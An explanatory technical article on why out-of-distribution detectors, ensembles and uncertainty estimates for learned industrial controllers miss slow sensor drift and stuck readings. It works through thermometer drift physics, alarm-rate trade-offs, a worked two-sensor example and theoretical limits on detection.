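# Why out-of-distribution and uncertainty detectors miss slow sensor drift

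## What is slow sensor drift, and which detectors are expected to catch it?

Sensor drift is an error in a sensor's reading that grows slowly while the sensor keeps working. A thermometer that is accurate at New Year may read 1 °C high by late February and 2 °C high by mid-April without looking broken on any single day. Drift matters most where a machine acts on readings that nobody checks. Factories, power stations and robots depend on controllers, programs that turn measurements into actions such as opening a valve. A learned controller gets its rule for acting from data or from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that rule is not guaranteed to work on inputs unlike those in training. Engineers therefore add detectors that raise an alarm when the inputs become unfamiliar. Slow drift is hard for these detectors to catch because a drifting reading usually stays within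 the range that the training data cover.

### Types of sensor fault

Engineers commonly sort sensor faults into four classes. *Method and apparatus for detecting and identifying faulty sensors in a process* (Google Patents), a patent on monitoring industrial plants, gives typical definitions.

| Fault | Reading when the true value is x | A thermometer in a tank at 70 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | x plus a constant error | reads 71.5 °C, and stays 1.5 °C high |
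| Drift | x plus an error that grows with time | reads 70.1 °C this week, 70.2 °C next week |
| Precision loss | x plus extra random noise | jumps about between 67 and 73 °C |
| Complete failure | a constant, or a signal unrelated to x | reads 0 °C, or holds 70.4 °C whatever the tank does |

Balaban, Saxena and colleagues write in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* that researchers have never agreed on how to classify sensor faults. Their own list also includes scaling, where the reading is the true value multiplied by a wrong factor. They treat drift as a bias whose size changes with time, and they note that most published models make it linear, although real drift may curve. They also mention the label "tame" for a fault whose signal stays close to the normal range and correlated with it, and say that bias and drift probably belong to that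 group.

A stuck value is a reading that stays at one level instead of following the measured quantity. The patent classifies it as a complete failure, but how easy it is to spot depends on the level. A thermometer stuck at 0 °C in a hot tank is obviously wrong, while one stuck at yesterday's reading of 70.4 °C is harder to spot. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that a channel can stay biased or stuck at its last valid reading "while still looking plausible".

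### Why instruments drift, and how fast

A platinum resistance thermometer, a standard industrial instrument, measures the resistance of a fine platinum wire or film and converts it into a temperature. *Guide to Secondary Thermometry* (Lopardo and Iacomini, 2021) describes several ways its readings can drift. Vibration and shock flex the wire, which hardens the metal and raises its resistance, so the same temperature then gives a higher reading. Moisture inside the casing lets current leak between the lead wires, which lowers the measured resistance and therefore the reading. In tests on 94 thermometers between 0 and 100 °C, the investigators attributed 69% of the cases of drift to moisture and 19% to strain in the metal.

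Good platinum thermometers drift very little. One group of researchers recalibrated instruments every year after ordinary use and found changes generally below 0.005 °C a year. Heat increases the drift. Of 47 thermometers that spent 18 months at 320 °C, 63% stayed within ±0.2 °C, and the rest drifted abnormally or failed. Balaban and colleagues say resistance thermometers can drift by up to several degrees a year after long exposure to high temperatures.

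Thermocouples infer temperature from the voltage along two joined wires of different metals, and in hot service they can drift faster still. Even at a constant temperature, the voltage changes over time because the metal itself changes, according to University of Cambridge's *Drift*. This happens partly because atoms in a hot alloy rearrange themselves. According to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) guide *Thermocouple Thermometry* (2021), four hours near 400 °C can alter the voltage per degree of a common type of wire by more than 1%. If the altered stretch of wire then lies where the temperature changes from hot to cold, the error can reach 4 °C at 400 °C. In *Thermoelectric stability of dual-wall and conventional type K and N thermocouples*, Tucker, Edler and colleagues (2022) kept conventional type N thermocouples at 1,200 °C for 500 hours and measured an average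 drift of −2.7 °C, or about 0.13 °C a day.

### What a controller does with a wrong reading

A controller receives the latest readings as numbers and applies a rule to them to produce an action. Suppose a learned controller is meant to keep a tank at 70 °C, and the tank is at 70 °C but the thermometer reads 72 °C. The controller applies the amount of cooling that suits a tank at 72 °C. Its training data contained many tanks that really were at 72 °C, and its rule fits those cases well, so its output is as firm and precise as it would be for a true reading. The tank cools to 68 °C, the thermometer now reads 70 °C, and the operator's screen shows nothing wrong.

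Tucker and colleagues warn that the unknown errors from drift can severely affect the process being controlled. Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* that sensor drift, sensor failure and growing noise can each make an otherwise competent learned controller collapse, typically when no expert is there to correct it.

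A conventional controller with a hand-written rule would also cool the tank. But a learned controller comes with training data and often with several trained models, and both can be used to test whether an input is familiar. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for such tests, describes their purpose as letting the system hand over, intervene or fall back on a safe controller after an alarm.

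### Detectors for learned controllers

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, or novelty detector, scores how much an input differs from the training distribution, which is the range and joint pattern of inputs in the data used to fit a model. One common score is the input's distance from the training average, measured in units of the normal spread and adjusted for how the inputs vary together. Another depends on how densely the training examples cluster around the input. A third comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. After training on normal data only, it should rebuild normal inputs well and strange ones badly, so the rebuilding error serves as the score, although Mittag and colleagues caution that flexible autoencoders sometimes rebuild abnormal inputs too well. All three scores measure how familiar an input is, not whether the sensor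 reading is accurate.

To measure ensemble disagreement, engineers train several models on the same task, each on a different random sample of the data, and use the spread of their outputs as the score. The spread is small where training examples are plentiful and grows where they are scarce, because the models extrapolate in different ways. Mittag and colleagues treat the score as a proxy for the models' lack of knowledge and advise against reading it as a complete measure of abnormality.

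Predictive uncertainty is a model's own estimate of how far its output may be wrong. A network can learn to output both a best guess and a standard deviation around it. In the controller that Lemmel and colleagues built, several networks each output an action this way, with a bell-shaped spread, and those with narrow spreads count for more in the final action. A wide spread could also serve as a warning, but only if the spread widens when a sensor goes wrong.

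### Older methods from industrial plants

Chemical plants and power stations had sensor monitoring long before they had neural networks. Monitoring by principal component analysis (PCA) relies on the tendency of readings from sensors in one plant to change together. The patent on Google Patents gives an example with five sensors, in which software reduces the readings to two underlying quantities and uses those to estimate each of the five readings. The estimates nearly match the readings when all the sensors are healthy, but differ from them when one sensor goes wrong. The difference between a reading and the value expected from a model or another sensor is called a residual, and a large residual sets off the alarm. Dunia, Qin and colleagues (1996), in *Identification of faulty sensors using principal component analysis*, used the same reconstruction, one variable at a time, to identify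 the faulty sensor, and tested it on data from a boiler. Practitioners usually summarize the comparison in two alarm statistics, T² and SPE.

Control charts with a memory use past readings as well as the current one. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up successive deviations from a reference value, so an error too small to notice once becomes visible after many repetitions. The EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart keeps a running average that gives older readings less and less weight. In theory both suit drift well, and Mittag and colleagues expected CUSUM to do best on lasting shifts. Their benchmark cannot confirm this for sensors, because its "gradual drift" is a slow change in the simulated machine, comparable to a stiffening joint, while the sensors stay accurate.

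### Thresholds, false alarms and delay

Each of these methods produces a score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using data from a reference period that they take as normal, for instance at the level that only 1% of normal scores exceed. The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples that trigger an alarm, here 1%. Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the first alarm it causes. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but lengthens the delay.

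A high alarm threshold can make a detector miss gradual changes. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. The one that best separated the gradual mechanical change from normal running compares each step of the lander with a learned model's prediction. Its scores during the fault exceeded scores from fault-free runs about 87% of the time. But its threshold was the highest score on a held-out set of normal data, and its average delay was 326 steps out of a possible 334, so in many runs it never raised an alarm.

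Short detection delays can also be misleading when reported without the false-positive rate. On another fault in the same benchmark, a change in dynamics only when the lander fired its main engine, CUSUM was the fastest detector, with an average delay of 146 steps. Yet its scores separated faulty from normal operation slightly worse than chance. Mittag and colleagues count any alarm after the fault starts as a detection, so a detector that raises alarms at random will eventually be counted as detecting the fault.

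How low the false-positive rate must be depends on how often the detector makes a decision. If it makes one every 30 seconds, that is 2,880 decisions a day. A false-positive rate of 5% then produces an average of 144 false alarms a day, a rate of 1% produces 29, and a rate of 0.1% produces about three. Limiting false alarms to one a week requires a rate of roughly 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Consecutive readings are similar, so the false alarms would come in bursts, but the average would be the same.

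The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association recommends the same average, 144 alarms a day, for a whole plant (Energy Institute, 2011). One detector on one set of sensors would use up that allowance with false alarms. Actual averages in the same source range from 900 a day to 2,000 in the power industry, so operators have little attention to spare. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should be useful and have a defined response. It cites the Milford Haven refinery, where staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion and fires of 1994.

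### An example with two thermometers

A small numerical case makes it possible to compare the detectors. Two sensors, A and B, measure the temperature of the same tank. The true temperature T varies from day to day around 70 °C, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 °C, so about 95% of days fall between 66 and 74 °C. Each sensor adds its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. B stays healthy. A starts to read high, by 0.02 °C more each day. With one reading a day from each sensor, the readings on day d of the drift are:

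A = T + 0.02 × d + noise of A

B = T + noise of B

After 10 days the drift in A equals the standard deviation of its noise, 0.2 °C. After 100 days it is 2 °C, as large as the standard deviation of the tank's temperature, and after a year it is 7.3 °C. Subtracting B from A removes the true temperature and leaves the drift plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.28 °C (0.2 × √2).

The drift in this example is fast for a platinum thermometer and represents a badly degraded sensor. It is more than a thousand times the 0.005 °C a year measured by recalibration in good instruments, though only about a sixth of the rate of the thermocouples at 1,200 °C. The fast drift favours the detectors, since a slower one would take longer to reach any given size.

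The example simplifies by treating days as independent. In a real plant, a warm day tends to follow a warm day, so a run of high readings can occur without any fault, and a chart that accumulates deviations will raise more false alarms than the calculation for independent days predicts. The example uses one reading a day because readings 30 seconds apart would violate the assumption far more. It also keeps the distribution of the true temperature constant, as if no controller acted on A's readings; in a working control loop, the growing error would slowly make the tank colder. With one decision a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means a false alarm every 100 days on average, and A drifts by 2 °C in that time.

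## Why does a drifting or stuck reading still look normal?

A detector that judges one input at a time compares a reading with the readings in its training data and has no access to the true temperature. A reading of 71 °C could come from an accurate thermometer in a tank at 71 °C, or from a thermometer that reads 1 °C high in a tank at 70 °C. The detector receives the same number in both cases, so it gives the same score.

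### What the scores measure

Mittag and colleagues give formulas for three common scores, and sensor A from the two-thermometer example illustrates them. A's healthy readings average 70 °C with a standard deviation of 2.01 °C, which combines the tank's variation (2 °C) with the sensor's own (0.2 °C).

The Mahalanobis distance is the usual distance score. For a set of readings x it is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

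where μ holds the training averages and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. For A alone the formula reduces to ((x − 70) / 2.01)². A reading of 71 °C scores 0.25. Healthy readings score 1 on average, and only 1% of them score above 6.6.

Kernel density estimation puts a small bump on each training reading and adds the bumps into a curve. The density score is the negative logarithm of the curve's height, so readings in sparse regions score high. For A, the curve is roughly bell-shaped, and its height at 71 °C is still 88% of its peak. With bell-shaped data, the density score and the Mahalanobis distance rank readings in the same order, so they raise the same alarms.

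An autoencoder's score is its squared rebuilding error. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) uses an autoencoder to monitor camera images in a simulated emergency braking system. It converts each score into a p-value, the share of held-out normal examples that score at least as high, and treats a very small p-value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The same conversion works for A's distance score. A reading of 71 °C has a p-value of 0.62, so 62% of healthy readings look at least as unusual.

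Drift can lower the score as well as raise it. On day 50, when A reads 1 °C high, a tank at 68 °C produces a reading of about 69 °C, which is closer to the average than the true temperature is. At that stage, the error makes the reading look more normal on 40% of days.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that rarity is the wrong quantity to measure. An operator wants to know the probability that an input came from a different source than the normal data. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), where p(x) is the density of x in normal data and p(x | OOD) is its density in abnormal data. A model of normal data provides only p(x).

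In one example, normal data are centred on 0 and abnormal data on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred on 0 describes the normal data perfectly, yet detection keeps improving as the model's centre moves further below 0 and its fit to the normal data worsens. The accurate model gives high anomaly scores to unusually low values, which causes false alarms because the abnormal data lie on the high side. A model centred far below 0 avoids this because it ranks inputs simply by how high they are.

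The same thing happens with sensor A. On day 50, a drifted reading has a higher distance score than a healthy reading only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking readings by their value instead raises the figure to 64%, but only someone who knows that sensor A drifts upwards would choose that ranking.

### A limit on every single-reading detector

No cleverer score can escape the overlap between healthy and faulty readings. The total variation distance measures how different two distributions are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same set of outcomes, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Any detector without memory divides the possible readings into those that trigger an alarm and those that do not. Its false-positive rate is the probability that a healthy reading falls in the alarm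 set, and its detection rate is the probability that a faulty one does. It follows that

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

The inequality comes from the theory of hypothesis testing and has uses beyond sensors. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses it to bound what a privacy attack can achieve, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to software for detecting machine-written text.

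For two bell curves of equal width σ whose centres are δ apart, the distance is 2Φ(δ / 2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. On day 50, δ is 1 °C and σ is 2.01 °C, so the distance is about 0.20. A detector can achieve a gap this large between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate only by raising an alarm whenever A reads above 70.5 °C. It then catches 60% of the drifted readings but also raises an alarm on 40% of the healthy ones.

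At a tolerable false-positive rate, the gap is much smaller. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the strongest test against one specified fault ranks inputs by how much more likely they are under the fault than in normal operation. For an upward drift, this test flags readings above a fixed limit. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit is 74.7 °C, and only 3.4% of readings on day 50 exceed it. The distance score does worse because half of its false alarms come from low readings.

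| Day of drift | Error in A | Total variation distance | Detected by the best upper limit | Detected by the distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 °C | 0.04 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 1 °C | 0.20 | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 2 °C | 0.38 | 9.2% | 5.7% |
| 259 | 5.2 °C | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |

(Both tests have a false-positive rate of 1%.)

A's average reading reaches the upper end of the range that contains 99% of healthy readings, 5.2 °C above the usual level, on day 259. Until then, most drifted readings fall inside that range. Over the first 50 days, the best upper limit raises about one alarm on average, compared with half an alarm for a healthy sensor, and nothing distinguishes that alarm from a false one.

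These figures depend on how much the tank's temperature normally varies, because a slow drift is hard to notice in a single reading when the measured quantity itself varies a lot. If the temperature varied by 0.2 °C instead of 2 °C, the same kind of test would catch 89% of readings on day 50. The bound also applies to one reading at a time, and *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance grows when a test judges many samples together.

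### Four ways for a reading to be abnormal

An unusual value is one sign that something is wrong. Another is a normal value that doesn't fit the other inputs, the sensor's recent readings, or what the controller has just done.

| What is abnormal | Slow drift in A | A stuck near its usual level |
|---|---|---|
| The value itself | Only after the error has grown to several degrees | No |
| The combination with other inputs | Yes, increasingly, if another input depends on the same temperature | Yes, on days when the tank is far from the stuck level |
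| The change over time | Hardly from one day to the next, but clearly over months | Yes, because the reading stops changing |
| The response to the controller's action | Hardly, because the reading still rises and falls by the right amount | Yes, because heating and cooling no longer move it |

Mittag and colleagues' lunar-lander benchmark includes several of these kinds of fault. When they shifted the recorded observations to a new level and widened their spread, a density detector scored the altered observations above normal ones 99.7% of the time. They also shuffled some inputs' values in time, which leaves each input's distribution unchanged but breaks its connection with the others. A detector that summarises short stretches of data separated the shuffled data from normal data almost perfectly.

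Delayed observations were much harder to detect. Mittag and colleagues replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed observation was a genuine state of the lander, so a density detector had nothing unusual to measure. The prediction model that did best on the gradual mechanical change also did best here, but it ranked delayed observations as more anomalous than normal ones only 70% of the time. Its alarm came after 323 steps on average, out of a possible 334.

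A prediction model of this kind can miss drift because consecutive readings contain almost the same error. If the model predicts tomorrow's reading from today's, most of the error cancels when the prediction is compared with the actual reading, leaving only the 0.02 °C of drift added in a day. The day-to-day changes in A's healthy readings have a standard deviation of 2.8 °C, which is 140 times as large.

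Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about persistent errors in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish sensory anomalies, which change only what the controller observes, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment behaves. A smudge on a camera lens is a sensory anomaly that causes systematic errors across images, and sensor drift is also a sensory anomaly. They point out that most earlier tests added fresh random noise at every step, which a detector can pick up from single steps. They expect prediction errors to be a poor guide to persistent faults that barely affect how one observation leads to the next.

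### Why a stuck sensor can score better than a healthy one

Suppose thermometer A sticks at 70.4 °C. Its distance score is then 0.04 every day. About 84% of healthy readings have a higher score, because a working thermometer follows the tank's temperature as it moves away from the average. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate therefore never raises an alarm for the stuck sensor, although it raises one on one healthy day in 100.

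Detectors miss the stuck sensor because nobody knows in advance where a sensor will stick, and a score based on rarity is lowest for readings near the average. The total variation bound does not explain the miss, because the healthy and stuck distributions are far apart. If A displays tenths of a degree, a healthy sensor reads exactly 70.4 °C on about 2% of days and the stuck sensor reads it every day, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.98. A detector that raised an alarm at exactly 70.4 °C would catch the fault immediately.

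With many sensors, being too close to average can be abnormal. For 50 independent sensors, the squared distances from average, measured in standard deviations, add up to around 50 in healthy data, with a standard deviation of 10. If every sensor froze at its average, the total would be zero. A distance detector would rate that as perfectly normal, even though healthy data would essentially never produce it. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from this mismatch between where a model's density is highest and where typical samples fall.

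A detector could therefore raise an alarm when the total is unusually low or unusually high. That would catch 50 frozen sensors, but one frozen sensor lowers the total by only about 1, far less than the total normally varies. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) object to the approach more generally in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They argue that many different regions contain nearly all the normal data, and that nothing makes the "typical" one the right choice for detecting faults.

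Testing for missing variation is more direct. In its manual on temperature and salinity data, the US Integrated Ocean Observing System strongly recommends a flat line test, which looks for a reading that stays the same, and suggests an attenuated signal test, which looks for a reading that varies too little (IOOS, 2020). In the two-thermometer example, an alarm after three identical daily readings in a row would catch the stuck sensor on its third day. A healthy sensor that displays tenths of a degree would set off a false alarm about once in 4,400 days, or roughly 12 years.

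Repeated readings are a less reliable sign of a stuck sensor in real data, because a slowly changing tank can produce them without any fault, and fast sampling makes them more common. Some stuck sensors also add electrical noise to their fixed level, so their readings are never identical. The attenuated signal test can help detect these sensors because the spread of their readings falls from 2 °C to 0.2 °C. Neither test helps with drift, because drift leaves both the noise and the daily variation in place.

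### How feedback keeps a faulty reading at its setpoint

The calculations so far let the tank's temperature vary independently of A. In a control loop, the controller adjusts the tank's temperature to bring A's reading to a setpoint, here 70 °C. Many industrial controllers use integral action, which means they keep adjusting as long as the reading differs from the setpoint. The tank therefore ends up too cold by the full error in A. By day 259 it has cooled to about 64.8 °C, while A still reads about 70 °C.

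The controller only has to correct the error that has appeared since its last adjustments. If it needs about a day to correct an error, A stays about 0.02 °C above the setpoint, a tenth of the sensor's noise, however large the total error becomes. The readings of a drifting sensor and a healthy one then have almost the same distribution (their total variation distance is close to zero), so a detector that looks only at A performs almost no better than chance.

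Some controllers hide drift less completely. One that cools in proportion to the gap between A's reading and the setpoint might let the tank temperature fall by 0.9 °C and leave A reading 0.1 °C high. The same controller also shrinks the slow, normal swings in A's reading tenfold, so the drift is as visible relative to those swings as it would be without control.

*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) simulates a related case in which the relation between the system's true state and its sensor readings gradually changes from step 300 onwards, while the physical system stays the same. A standard predictive controller, which plans ahead using a model of the system, relies on the biased readings and keeps missing its target. A more cautious version, designed to tolerate disturbances, stays within its limits but cannot correct the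 bias either.

A stuck sensor in the same loop can do more damage. If A sticks at 70.4 °C, the gap to the setpoint never closes, and integral action increases the cooling until the valve is fully open. A still reads 70.4 °C as the tank gets colder. If A sticks at exactly 70 °C, the controller stops correcting, and the tank's temperature changes with its surroundings.

A detector that also receives the controller's actions has more evidence of the drift, because holding a reading of 70 °C now takes more cooling than it used to. But hot weather or a change in the material entering the tank can also increase the need for cooling. The tank has actually become colder, so other instruments may respond too, making the faulty one harder to find.

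### Past drift in the training data

If a sensor drifts while the training data are being collected, the detector will count some of the drifted readings as normal. Suppose that nobody noticed A drift from 0 to 4 °C high over a 200-day reference period, after which a technician recalibrated it. The training readings then have an average of 72 °C instead of 70 °C and a standard deviation of 2.3 °C instead of 2 °C. A detector that fits a bell curve to them sets its upper 99% limit at 78 °C instead of 75.2 °C. If A drifts again at the same rate, its average reading reaches the limit after about 400 days instead of 259.

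The lower limit also moves, to about 66 °C. The recalibrated sensor falls below it on 2.4% of days, so the detector raises more false alarms than its designers intended. Once A has drifted 2 °C high again, the alarm rate drops to 0.3%, so a growing fault would reduce the number of alarms for the first few months.

Retraining can introduce the same problem later. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that retraining a robot's control policy after every deviation can teach it to compensate for a deteriorating machine. A loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration, while repeated failures on a correctly observed new object may justify new training data. The paper therefore recommends recording the hardware configuration, the observations, and the measured response to each action. For a thermometer, calibration dates would serve the same purpose by showing which stretches of data are trustworthy.

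A detector can perform very badly when the model has trained on the kind of data it is supposed to flag. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test set in which the examples labelled as out-of-distribution included a class from the model's training data. The detector ranked these supposed outliers above normal examples only 33% of the time, worse than guessing. Correcting the labels raised the figure to 91%. That error was easy to fix, but unnoticed drift in a plant's records is harder to remove because there is no label to correct.

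### When OOD detection cannot be learned

Several theorems describe how much a detector can learn from normal data alone. Zhang and colleagues proved that no detector can beat chance against every possible kind of abnormal data. The theorem covers methods that judge each input separately by its score, provided different inputs can share a score. It holds even if the method uses the exact distribution of normal data.

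To illustrate the proof, suppose thermometer A turned every reading below 70 °C into one equally far above 70 °C, so that 68 °C became 72 °C. All its readings would then be at or above 70 °C, which is plainly abnormal. But their distances from 70 °C would have the same distribution as before, so the distance score would flag the faulty readings exactly as often as it flags normal ones. A different score could catch this fault but would miss others, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers must specify which abnormal distributions they want to detect. They also proved that every detector makes some errors when normal and abnormal inputs can take the same values.

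*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as learnable if one method can approach the best possible performance as its supply of normal data grows, for every pair of normal and abnormal distributions under consideration. If any pair is allowed, the task is not learnable except in trivial cases, because the two distributions can overlap. Where healthy and faulty inputs coincide, the best threshold depends on how common faults are, and normal training data contain no information about that.

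Fang and colleagues proved that learning to detect abnormal inputs can fail even when they don't overlap with normal ones. This can happen if the available decision rules can accept infinitely many inputs as normal and have limited complexity, in a technical sense that covers ordinary neural networks of fixed size. Without overlap, the task is learnable if there are finitely many possible inputs and the set of decision rules is rich enough. A thermometer that displays tenths of a degree has finitely many possible readings, but this result does not apply to it because its healthy and drifted readings overlap.

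*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) is a more optimistic reply. It allows the amount of training data needed to depend on the distribution. Even then, a lack of overlap between normal and abnormal inputs is not enough by itself to make detection learnable. But detection becomes learnable if a gap of known size separates the two, or if they do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data often have such properties.

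When a single sensor drifts slowly, its healthy and drifted readings overlap for a long time. Even if A's readings never strayed more than 6 °C from their average, the overlap would end only when the error passed 12 °C, after about 600 days. Knowing that A drifts upwards helps a little, because a designer can then replace the distance score with an upper limit and detect 3.4% of readings on day 50 instead of 2.0%. That is the most that A's reading alone allows at the same false-positive rate. More information about the tank raises that maximum. Adding B's reading as a second input increases the total variation distance between healthy and drifted data on day 50 from 0.20 to 0.92.

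## Why do ensembles and uncertainty estimates stay confident on a wrong reading?

A model calculates its uncertainty from the same sensor reading as its output. If the reading is wrong but ordinary, the model produces the same uncertainty as it would if that reading were correct. Uncertainty estimates can therefore miss the same errors as a check on the reading itself.

Suppose a learned controller sets a cooling valve from thermometer A's reading alone. Engineers fitted it to 400 days of valve settings chosen by operators who had an accurate reference thermometer. A was working correctly then, and its readings ranged from 64 to 76 °C. The operators' settings averaged 50% open at 70 °C and rose by 5 percentage points per degree, with a standard deviation of 2 points around that line.

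On day 50 of the drift, the tank is at 70 °C but sensor A reads 71 °C, so the controller opens the valve to 55% instead of 50%. The controller's rule opens the valve 5 percentage points further for each additional degree, so a 1 °C error in the reading causes a 5-point error in the valve opening.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to settle which model is right, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, such as the scatter in the operators' settings, and more data do not remove it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give the usual way of splitting the variance of a prediction ŷ at input x:

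Var(ŷ | x) = E_θ[Var(ŷ | x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[ŷ | x, θ])

θ stands for the parameters of one plausible model. The aleatoric part, E_θ[Var(ŷ | x, θ)], is the average noise variance that the plausible models predict. The epistemic part, Var_θ(E[ŷ | x, θ]), is the variance of their mean predictions. Both parts take the input x as given.

The formula therefore has no term for an error in x itself. In *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, Martin and Elster (2021) write the reading as x = ζ + ε, where ζ is the true value and ε is the sensor's error. The user wants the output for ζ, but the model computes it for x. Martin and Elster point out that neither the noise term nor the uncertainty about θ accounts for the difference.

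*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) shows that sensor errors present during training increase aleatoric uncertainty, because the outcome varies more around a noisy reading than around the true value. In the example, A's ordinary noise of 0.2 °C contributes about 1 point to the scatter of 2 points. Drift that starts after training adds nothing to that scatter, so the noise estimate stays at 2 points while the error grows.

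### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, often five or ten, trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Each network takes the reading and outputs a best guess and a variance. The ensemble's prediction is the average guess, and its total variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their guesses. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) derives this sum for an ensemble that diagnoses faults in a two-tank system.

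On day 50 every network receives the same 71 °C, a value with many training examples around it, so their guesses agree.

A simpler ensemble makes the spread easy to calculate. If each member is a straight line fitted to a different random sample of the 400 days, the standard deviation of their outputs at reading x is approximately

(2 / √400) × √(1 + ((x − 70) / 2.01)²)

The spread is 0.10 points at 70 °C and 0.11 points at 71 °C. The valve setting is wrong by 5 points, about 45 times the spread. With aleatoric uncertainty included, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 59%, which excludes the correct setting of 50%.

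Deep ensembles usually train every member on the same data. Jiménez and colleagues argue that the spread between members therefore misses the variation that a different training set would cause. If the members were straight lines fitted to the same data, they would be identical, and their spread would be zero even at 80 °C. The spread also misses errors that all members share. In an experiment on artificial data, the networks all failed in the same way to learn a difficult part of a curve, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low there. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating such estimates as lower bounds.

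*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) measured how a shared error affects an ensemble's uncertainty estimates, on a task without sensors. Ten networks predicted how a bumper beam deforms in a crash, and their average prediction was off by 2.89%. But bands meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it 42.2% of the time on average over five test runs. In the worst run they contained it 5% of the time, because nine of the ten networks agreed almost perfectly on a wrong answer. The networks themselves caused this shared error, whereas a drifting sensor introduces one through the input that every network receives.

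### Monte Carlo dropout and Gaussian processes

Monte Carlo dropout gets many predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of the network's units on each pass to help prevent overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same input through the network perhaps 50 or 100 times, and use the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. Dropout changes the network but not the reading, so every pass starts from the same 71 °C.

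A Gaussian process makes predictions from similarity between inputs. Its kernel, k(x, x′), specifies how closely the outputs at two inputs should be related, and it usually falls as the inputs move apart. For training inputs X and a new input x*, the variance of the predicted curve is

k(x*, x*) − k(x*, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x*)

K contains the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The term k(x*, x*) is the variance before any data are observed, and the rest of the formula subtracts the reduction due to the training data. This subtraction removes most of the variance near many training inputs, but almost none far from all of them, where k(x*, X) is close to zero.

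The standard deviation depends on where the new reading lies relative to the training readings, not on the true temperature. With the kernel 15² × exp(−|x − x′| / 10) and the 400 training days, it is about 0.9 points for readings of both 70 and 71 °C. For a reading of 80 °C, beyond the training data, it is about 11 points.

### When the spread does rise

Ensemble spread is a function of the inputs, so the limit on single-reading detectors also applies to it. For the straight-line ensemble, the spread rises and falls with the Mahalanobis distance and would trigger the same alarms. If A sticks at 70.4 °C, the spread stays near its minimum as long as the fault lasts.

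The spread does grow once readings approach the edge of the training data. A's average reading reaches 76 °C on day 300, when the valve setting is already wrong by 30 points.

An unusual combination of inputs can raise the spread much sooner. Suppose the controller uses both thermometers, and on day 50 A reads 71 °C while B reads 70 °C. In training, the difference between them had a standard deviation of 0.28 °C. The spread of a straight-line ensemble is about 0.37 points, and only 1% of healthy days exceed 0.32, so a typical day 50 would trigger an alarm. The valve error also halves to 2.5 points because the controller relies equally on both sensors. Neural networks may not do as well, because their spread depends on whether their random starting weights lead them to give different outputs for the unfamiliar combination.

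### Measurements under sensor faults

*Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where ensemble disagreement responded clearly to degraded sensors. A satellite's gyroscope measures rotation but drifts, while its star trackers are noisier but don't drift. The team trained five networks to predict the gyroscope's error from one second of gyroscope and star tracker readings. The data came from 100 simulated runs of about 3.2 hours each.

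They then degraded the readings at three strengths by adding noise and vibration, giving the gyroscope an extra bias and a growing drift, and freezing the star-tracker readings for 2, 5 or 15 seconds at a time. Disagreement between the networks rose with each increase in strength and overlapped little with its normal range. The networks' own noise estimates also rose, but overlapped more with their normal range.

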